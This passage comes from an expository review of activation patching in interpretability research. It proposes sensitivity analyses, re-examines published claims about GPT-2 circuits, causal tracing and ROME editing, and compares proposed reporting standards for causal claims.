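
changes to the prompts, where the brackets mean rounding down. With p_del = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for instance, this is five changes.

The certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones, at the same or higher accuracy, in tests on GPT-2 small with the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, among others. The method is a sensitivity analysis, but only for the sample of prompts. Five changes are also very few in a set of 1,000 prompts, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a population with a different mixture of sentences.

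### A sensitivity analysis for patching

Sensitivity analysis also makes sense for the assumptions that patching does borrow from causal mediation analysis. The following procedure is a proposal, not a published method. The researcher first states a claim precisely enough to test numerically, such as "this head has the largest effect" or "this head raises the logit difference". They then vary one quantity for each assumption until the claim fails.

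| Assumption | What to vary | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The component's effect doesn't depend on the state of its bypass | The patch direction, using a weight λ that runs from 0 for denoising to 1 for noising | The smallest change in λ that reverses the claim |
| Other components work as they normally do | The other components, by ablating some of them first | The smallest set that reverses the claim |
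| The inserted value is a fair comparison | The replacement value: matched, resampled, mean or zero | The replacements that reverse the claim |
| The prompts differ only in the named concept | The prompt contrast | The most similar pair of prompts that reverses the claim |
| The sampled prompts represent the population of interest | The prompt sample, using the share p that comes from one half of it | The smallest p that reverses the claim |

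For the patch direction, the score is a weighted average of the two effects:

$$S(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{PIE}+\lambda\,\mathrm{TIE} = \mathrm{PIE}+\lambda\,\mathrm{INT}$$

This is the head's average effect if a share λ of the tests use a clean bypass and the rest use a corrupted one. The network need not be linear.

For the prompt sample, suppose someone divides the prompt pairs into two equal halves in any way they like, for example by name order. In the original sample, each half has a weight of 50%. A new population gives one half a share p and the other 1 − p. Let μ be the average effect and σ its standard deviation across pairs. The average of any half lies within one σ of μ, so the new average can differ from the old one by at most (2p − 1)σ. It can't change sign until p reaches

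$$p = \tfrac12\left(1+\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\right)$$

If |μ| is larger than σ, no such mixture can reverse the sign. This holds for any shape of distribution, but only for populations made up of the same kinds of prompts.

Anyone with the model can test these thresholds by changing the patch direction or ablating another head. An E-value can't be tested this way because it concerns a confounder that nobody has measured.

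### Applying it to L9H9

Vaidyanathan and colleagues published enough data to do part of the analysis for the heads of the IOI circuit. The table covers two claims about the Name Mover L9H9, which ranks 1st by PIE but 12th by TIE, and one about the Negative Name Mover L11H10.

| What varies | L9H9 has the largest effect of any head (from its PIE) | L9H9 raises the logit difference (from its TIE) | L11H10 lowers the logit difference (from either) |
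|---|---|---|---|
| Patch direction | Fails at λ = 0.74 | Holds for every λ | Holds for every λ |
| Other components | Needs new runs | Holds after ablating any one Backup Name Mover | Holds after ablating any one S-Inhibition head, but may fail after three |
| Replacement value | Needs new runs | Needs new runs | Needs new runs |
| Prompt contrast | Needs new runs | Needs new runs | Needs new runs |
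| Prompt sample | L9H6 can't overtake it until p = 85% | Can't fail until p = 75% | Holds for every p |

The first threshold is λ = 0.74, where L9H9's score (2.575 − 2.281λ) equals that of the S-Inhibition head L8H6 (−0.021 + 1.235λ). Both score 0.89 there, and no other head overtakes L9H9 at a smaller λ. The claim that L9H9 has the largest effect therefore fails under ordinary noising (λ = 1), which is standard practice, so it should always be stated with the patch direction. The rival claim, that L8H6 has the largest effect, is more fragile, since it holds at λ = 1 but fails once λ drops by 0.26.

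The weaker claim, that L9H9 raises the logit difference, holds for any choice of patch direction and when any single backup is ablated. Cross-interactions are symmetric, so the published values for the backups also show how ablating each one would change L9H9's TIE, which would lie between 0.280 (without L9H0) and 0.440 (without L10H2). Other components can also be changed without ablating them, and Kadu and colleagues test one such change with their four-point contrast.

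The prompt sample is a more serious problem. The published 95% interval implies that the TIE of L9H9 has a standard deviation of about 0.60 across prompt pairs, twice its mean of 0.294. The average TIE could therefore fall to zero in a population where prompts like those in the half of the sample with the lower effects made up 75% of the total. This is the worst case, in which all the variation lies between the two halves. Changing the proportions of the two halves could not reverse the sign of the PIE, because its mean of 2.575 is more than twice its standard deviation of 1.18.

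L11H10 is the stable case. It ranks 143rd of 144 heads for every value of λ, with a PIE of −0.849 and a TIE of −0.828. Both means are about 1.3 standard deviations below zero, so changing the mixture of halves can't reverse the sign either.

It is most vulnerable to changes in the state of other components. Ablating L8H6 halves this Negative Name Mover's harmful effect, from −0.828 to −0.408, and the other three S-Inhibition heads also have positive cross-interactions with it. If these interactions were additive, ablating L8H6, L7H9 and L8H10 together would raise its TIE to about +0.06. This prediction is untested, and interactions among larger groups of heads could change it. A similar change does occur in the other Negative Name Mover, L10H7, which ranks last by both PIE and TIE but whose TIE rises to +0.27 when all three Name Movers are ablated. A claim that is stable when the patch direction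 changes can therefore still depend on the state of a few other heads.

Filling in the two empty rows would take new runs, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't report either head's effects under other replacement values or prompt contrasts. They do report such comparisons for other components. The claim that induction head L5H5 is among the 26 most important heads by TIE holds when the corrupted prompt uses new names but fails when it swaps the original ones. The claim that MLP2 partly duplicates MLP1 in the Greater-Than task holds under two replacement values, with a cross-interaction of +0.216 for mean values and +0.194 for values from the matched corrupted prompt. The cross-interaction also keeps its sign for each of the other five pairs of early MLPs.

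Like patching itself, the table is limited because it varies only one thing at a time. For example, L10H0 ranks third by PIE, and with denoising alone it can't overtake L9H9 until one half of the prompts has a share of at least 89%. If λ is 0.5, which by itself leaves L9H9 comfortably in first place, that threshold falls to 74%. Two changes that are harmless separately could therefore reverse a claim together, so at least the combinations likely to occur in practice are worth testing.

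## Which published claims survive

Most patching papers make several claims, and the evidence can be conclusive for one and very thin for another. The table lists five common kinds of claim, roughly from weakest to strongest, with the assumptions each one adds.

| Claim | Added assumptions |
|---|---|
| Patching this component changes the output on these prompts | The patch does what the paper describes |
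| This component has the largest effect | The patch direction, replacement value and outcome metric suit the question |
| This component accounts for a given share of the effect | Its effect doesn't overlap or interact with the effects of other components |
| This circuit is complete | No component outside the circuit contributes to the behaviour or could take it over, on any prompt of the relevant kind |
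| The model stores or computes something here | The prompts differ only in that thing, and the component produces it instead of just passing it on |

The order isn't strict, because someone can show what a head computes without knowing the rest of its circuit. Claims about shares are especially easy to misread, because the shares of overlapping or redundant components can add up to more than 100%.

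A paper's wording often turns a weaker claim into a stronger one. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Typical examples used "encodes" and "the circuit" to describe patching results. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

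### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues made the kinds of claim about GPT-2 that researchers still make about newer models. For their neuron experiments, they put 169 professions into 17 sentence templates and replaced each profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype. In GPT-2 small, this multiplied the ratio of the less stereotypical pronoun's probability to the more stereotypical one's by about 113 on average. In a copy of the model with random weights, the ratio rose by only 12%, so the effect comes from training.

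It's less clear that the effect is gender bias. An unbiased model should expect "he" after "The man said that". In the paper's example, the ratio of "he" to "she" rises from 0.14 for "nurse" to 13.1 for "man". A model with no stereotype about nurses would start at 1 and could still reach 13.1, which is 57% of that change on the logit scale. A neuron with a large indirect effect may therefore carry the ordinary meaning of "man". The neurons with the largest effects were in the first hidden layer and the word embeddings (the vectors that first represent each word), which fits this explanation.

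Vig and colleagues also described the neurons as synergistic, because patching all of them together raised the ratio by 112 times its original value, while their separate effects added up to only 4.0 times. Much of this gap could come from measuring effects on the ratio scale. If 1,000 neurons each raised the ratio by 0.4% and didn't interact on the logit scale, their separate effects on the ratio would sum to 4.0, but patching them together would multiply it by about 54.

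The best-known result, that ten attention heads match the effect of all 144, holds for the sentences Vig and colleagues tested. Many of the other 134 heads lower the effect and can cancel others that raise it, so the result doesn't mean that those 134 do nothing. For GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues kept 87 of 160 sentences from their main dataset, dropping those with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. The average total effect was 0.249 in the sentences they kept and 0.115 in the full set.

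Similar concentration appeared in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict the next word. In BERT, which fills in missing words, it appeared under one way of scoring the answers but not another. The ranking of heads is less secure than the concentration, because noising and denoising produce only moderately similar rankings for GPT-2 small on a gender-bias task. The ten-head result comes from denoising, so it doesn't establish whether the model needs those ten heads.

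### The IOI circuit

The claim that patching the heads of the IOI circuit changes the logit difference survives, and anyone can check it by rerunning the patches. The claim about which head matters most needs qualifying, because the answer depends on the patch direction. So does the claim about the circuit's share of the effect, which depends on whether the other heads are working. The claim that the circuit is complete fails, because those other heads also contribute to the behaviour.

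Even finding the heads depends on which part of the prompt researchers change. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for 13 of the circuit's heads by denoising one head at a time on 500 prompts. When they changed only the second mention of the repeated name, they detected seven heads by swapping in the other name and eight by adding random noise. Each search found only one of the three Name Movers. When they changed the two opening names instead, almost every method they tried found all three.

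The claim that the Name Movers copy names has held up better than the claim of a complete circuit, mainly because Wang and colleagues also tested it on the heads' weights. Kadu and colleagues' four-point result on how the heads combine is still exploratory. All of these measurements used template sentences, so they don't show how much the circuit contributes in ordinary text.

### Where GPT-2 XL recalls facts

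The most influential claim about fact storage came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added random noise to the vectors for each prompt's subject (here, "The Space Needle"), which cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored the clean values one token at a time, a procedure they called causal tracing.

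| What they restored at the subject's last token | Average rise in the probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| The residual stream after layer 15, the best single layer | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs in the best run of ten layers | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs in the best run of ten layers | 1.6 points |
| One layer's MLP output | Generally negligible |

The total effect was 18.6 points, so restoring a single vector recovered nearly half of it. But the stream after layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers wrote there, so this result alone doesn't show which component recalled the fact. To investigate the MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at one layer while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring higher layers still did. Doing the same with attention produced no such change.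 This is good evidence that the middle MLPs help turn a subject's name into an answer.

Meng and colleagues then proposed that these MLPs store the facts. To test this, they developed ROME, a method that changes one MLP weight matrix to insert a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. After an edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer on nearly all the original prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases, and its answers about similar subjects mostly stayed the same. The edits generalised best in the middle layers at the subject's last token. They took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

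### How the corruption and the metric change the result

The location looks less precise when the corruption method changes. Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing on 145 pairs of factual prompts, using both noise and swapped subjects, where a similar subject replaces the original, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Restoring MLPs produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped subjects. Across window sizes (the number of neighbouring layers restored together), the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

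Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal operation, and their best evidence comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. On clean prompts, the Name Mover heads gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. When noise was added to the repeated name, they divided their attention almost evenly between the two names. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovered all of the lost logit difference when the repeated name had been swapped for another, but only about half of it when noise had been added.

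A simpler reason to expect different results is that the two corruptions are also different treatments. Noise removes most of the model's information about the Eiffel Tower, while the swap preserves whatever the two landmarks have in common. A component that detects famous landmarks could have a large indirect effect in the first experiment and none in the second. Zhang and Nanda don't call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, the swaps gave the sharper peak.

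The claim about the subject's last token depends on the metric. With swapped subjects, the total MLP effect at that token was 4.33 times the total at the subject's middle tokens when measured in probability, but 1.22 times when measured in logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the total effect measured in logit difference was smaller at the last token than at the middle tokens.

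Restoring several layers together also exaggerates how concentrated the effect is. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effects for windows of three, five and ten layers were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers in a window may work together, or restoring all of them may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the 6.6-point effect comes from restoring ten layers jointly and can't be attributed to the middle layer alone.

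### Whether tracing predicts where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the argument from editing on 652 individual facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, it measured the tracing effect at several layers and how well ROME replaced the fact when it edited each of those layers. If ROME works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

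The causal tracing effect did not predict how well ROME edits succeeded in GPT-J. At layer 6, ROME's default for that model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures slightly understate the value of tracing. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Here the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most on a task modelled on tracing, in which they edited the model to give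 the correct answer despite noise added to the subject.

A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm where a fact was stored. An edit at one layer can apparently override information from other layers, and Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do. Tracing measures which activations carry information during a run, while editing tests which weights can change the answer, so the finding doesn't refute tracing either.

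Later work supports part of the original account. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes diffusion models, which fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In all four models it traced, MLPs mattered at the subject's last token in early to middle layers, and attention mattered near the answer in later layers. Disabling the MLPs supported the first finding, which is useful because denoising alone can't show that the model needs them. The peak effect was weaker in the diffusion models, so recall seems to be more spread out in them.

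Researchers still dispute whether facts are stored in a few layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) takes the opposing view, as its title indicates. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) tries to make models that process images and text forget particular people. It treats causal involvement and editable storage as separate questions, and combines tracing with tests of the weights, including transplanting them. The original tracing experiments changed only activations, so they did not test the weights in this way.

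The claim that models process the subject of a factual question at the early MLP site survives, at least for short prompts. The narrow peak there depends on the choice of corruption, metric and window. The tracing evidence does not establish that facts are stored at that site, and neither does the success of ROME.

### Misleading comments in code

In the more recent *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) studied what language models do when a comment or function name contradicts the code. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python functions. In the first version, the words and the code agree. The second creates a conflict by slightly changing the words, such as "odd" instead of "even", and the third by slightly changing the code. They asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each function's output and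 to write tests for it. The models often followed the misleading words, and conflicts significantly reduced their accuracy on both tasks.

This design avoids several of the older problems. The prompts are ordinary code and use no noise. Changing the words and the code separately helps distinguish their effects. Abdelsalam and colleagues also patched in both directions. However, they required each pair to create a conflict for at least one of the four models, so the error rates may overstate how often models go wrong on misleading code in general.

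Their causal claim concerns the residual stream, which they patched at one layer and one token at a time. The output depended on the words or code they had changed in early layers, on a few tokens between those and the end of the prompt in middle layers, and on the end of the prompt in late layers. They conclude that a small number of states carry most of the recoverable signal.

The architecture guarantees the beginning and end of this pattern for any two prompts that differ in one early token. Replacing that token's stream before the first layer is the same as changing the prompt, so it must restore the whole difference. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the final token's stream, so replacing that stream must also restore the whole difference.

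The results are most informative in the middle layers, where the signal could have spread across many tokens but apparently didn't. Single-site patches show that these states can shift the output, but not how much of the signal they carry together, because neighbouring layers may carry the same information. To test that, researchers would need to patch the important tokens jointly and then patch all the others. The results already help researchers choose where to look next, one of the uses Abdelsalam and colleagues propose.

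### An audit of stated assumptions

Lin and Liu argue that the underlying problem is that authors seldom state what their causal claims assume. In their audit of ten papers, six discussed their assumptions in part and four did not discuss them at all. None of the ten had a section dedicated to assumptions, and neither did any of the 30 papers in a second audit.

The first audit also checked for "validation metric substitution", which means treating a good score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two. For example, a paper might report that a circuit is faithful and conclude that it is the model's mechanism, without considering other circuits that could be equally faithful. Five of the ten papers did this and three did so partly. The other two were both about the failures of such scores. In the second audit, 19 of 30 papers did it under a strict rule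 for resolving disagreements between coders, and 26 did under a permissive one. Under the strict rule, two of the seven papers on activation patching did it, compared with all six on sparse autoencoders.

The audit illustrates the problem better than it measures it. Its main weaknesses are that the first ten papers were chosen deliberately and that the coders read only the abstracts of the other 30. Reading only abstracts also affects the count of substitutions, because an abstract has little room to separate a score from a causal claim.

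The coders also disagreed often. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 on substitution and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Another coder repeated these judgements for the 30 papers and agreed even less with the final labels, with kappas of 0.25 and 0.08.

### Two reporting standards

Lin and Liu propose five requirements for papers that make causal claims, and Kadu and colleagues propose a six-item checklist for patching studies. The table groups the requirements and checklist items by subject.

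| Subject | Lin and Liu | Kadu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal, and name the strategy that supports it | Declare which hypotheses are under consideration before using the outputs to adjust them |
| Assumptions | List them in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each | No separate list |
| Interventions | No specific requirement | Record the internal states that the patches produce, and match the ranges of replacement values when comparing designs |
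| Tests | For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it | Check a model's predictions on patches not used to fit it, and run the four-point contrast before claiming that an effect carries over |
| Uncertainty | Explain how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail | Measure rounding error, and allow for prompts and replacement values that aren't independent |

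The two lists complement each other. A paper could meet Lin and Liu's list with careful prose and very little new data, and it could meet Kadu and colleagues' list with excellent data but never mention that the prompts differ in more than the named concept. Neither list explicitly includes the patch direction, so a paper could follow both and still report an "indirect effect" that might be either a PIE or a TIE.

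Lin and Liu use the IOI paper as an example. Their rules would have required it to state the assumption that the circuit contains every route by which the model performs the task. The later ablations contradict that assumption, so stating it would at least have shown readers what to check. Lin and Liu also fault the paper for not engaging with an objection, which is less fair because Makelov and colleagues published that objection a year later.

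Their requirements also make more sense for stronger claims. If the claim is only that a patch changed the output on certain prompts, the experiment computes the effect directly, and a section on identification would add little. The assumptions that Lin and Liu list for patching, such as a complete circuit and no dormant parallel routes, apply to claims that go beyond this.

### Objections to disclosure

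Some researchers regard interpretability as engineering and judge a method by whether it works. Lin and Liu reply that their rules apply only to papers that use causal language, and that anyone else can describe their results without it. The history of ROME supports this reply, because its edits succeed whether or not the edited layer stored the fact. An engineer can therefore use the method without claiming that the layer stored the fact.

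Others think formal disclosure is premature for such a young field. Lin and Liu answer that they don't impose a particular causal framework, and that authors would only have to state what their own experiments already require. But the low agreement between coders gives this objection some support. Lin and Liu attribute this to papers not stating their assumptions clearly, but it could also mean that researchers don't yet agree on what counts as stating one. Even so, an author can say which prompt was the baseline and what replaced the component before the field settles its terminology.

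A third worry is that the new sections would become boilerplate. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions and tests from perfunctory checklists, and they supply templates for each method. Templates could easily make the problem worse, since authors can copy them without running any experiments. Measurements are harder to fill in this way, because an author could copy "we assume that the circuit is complete" into any paper but would have to ablate the heads outside the circuit to report how far the logit difference falls.
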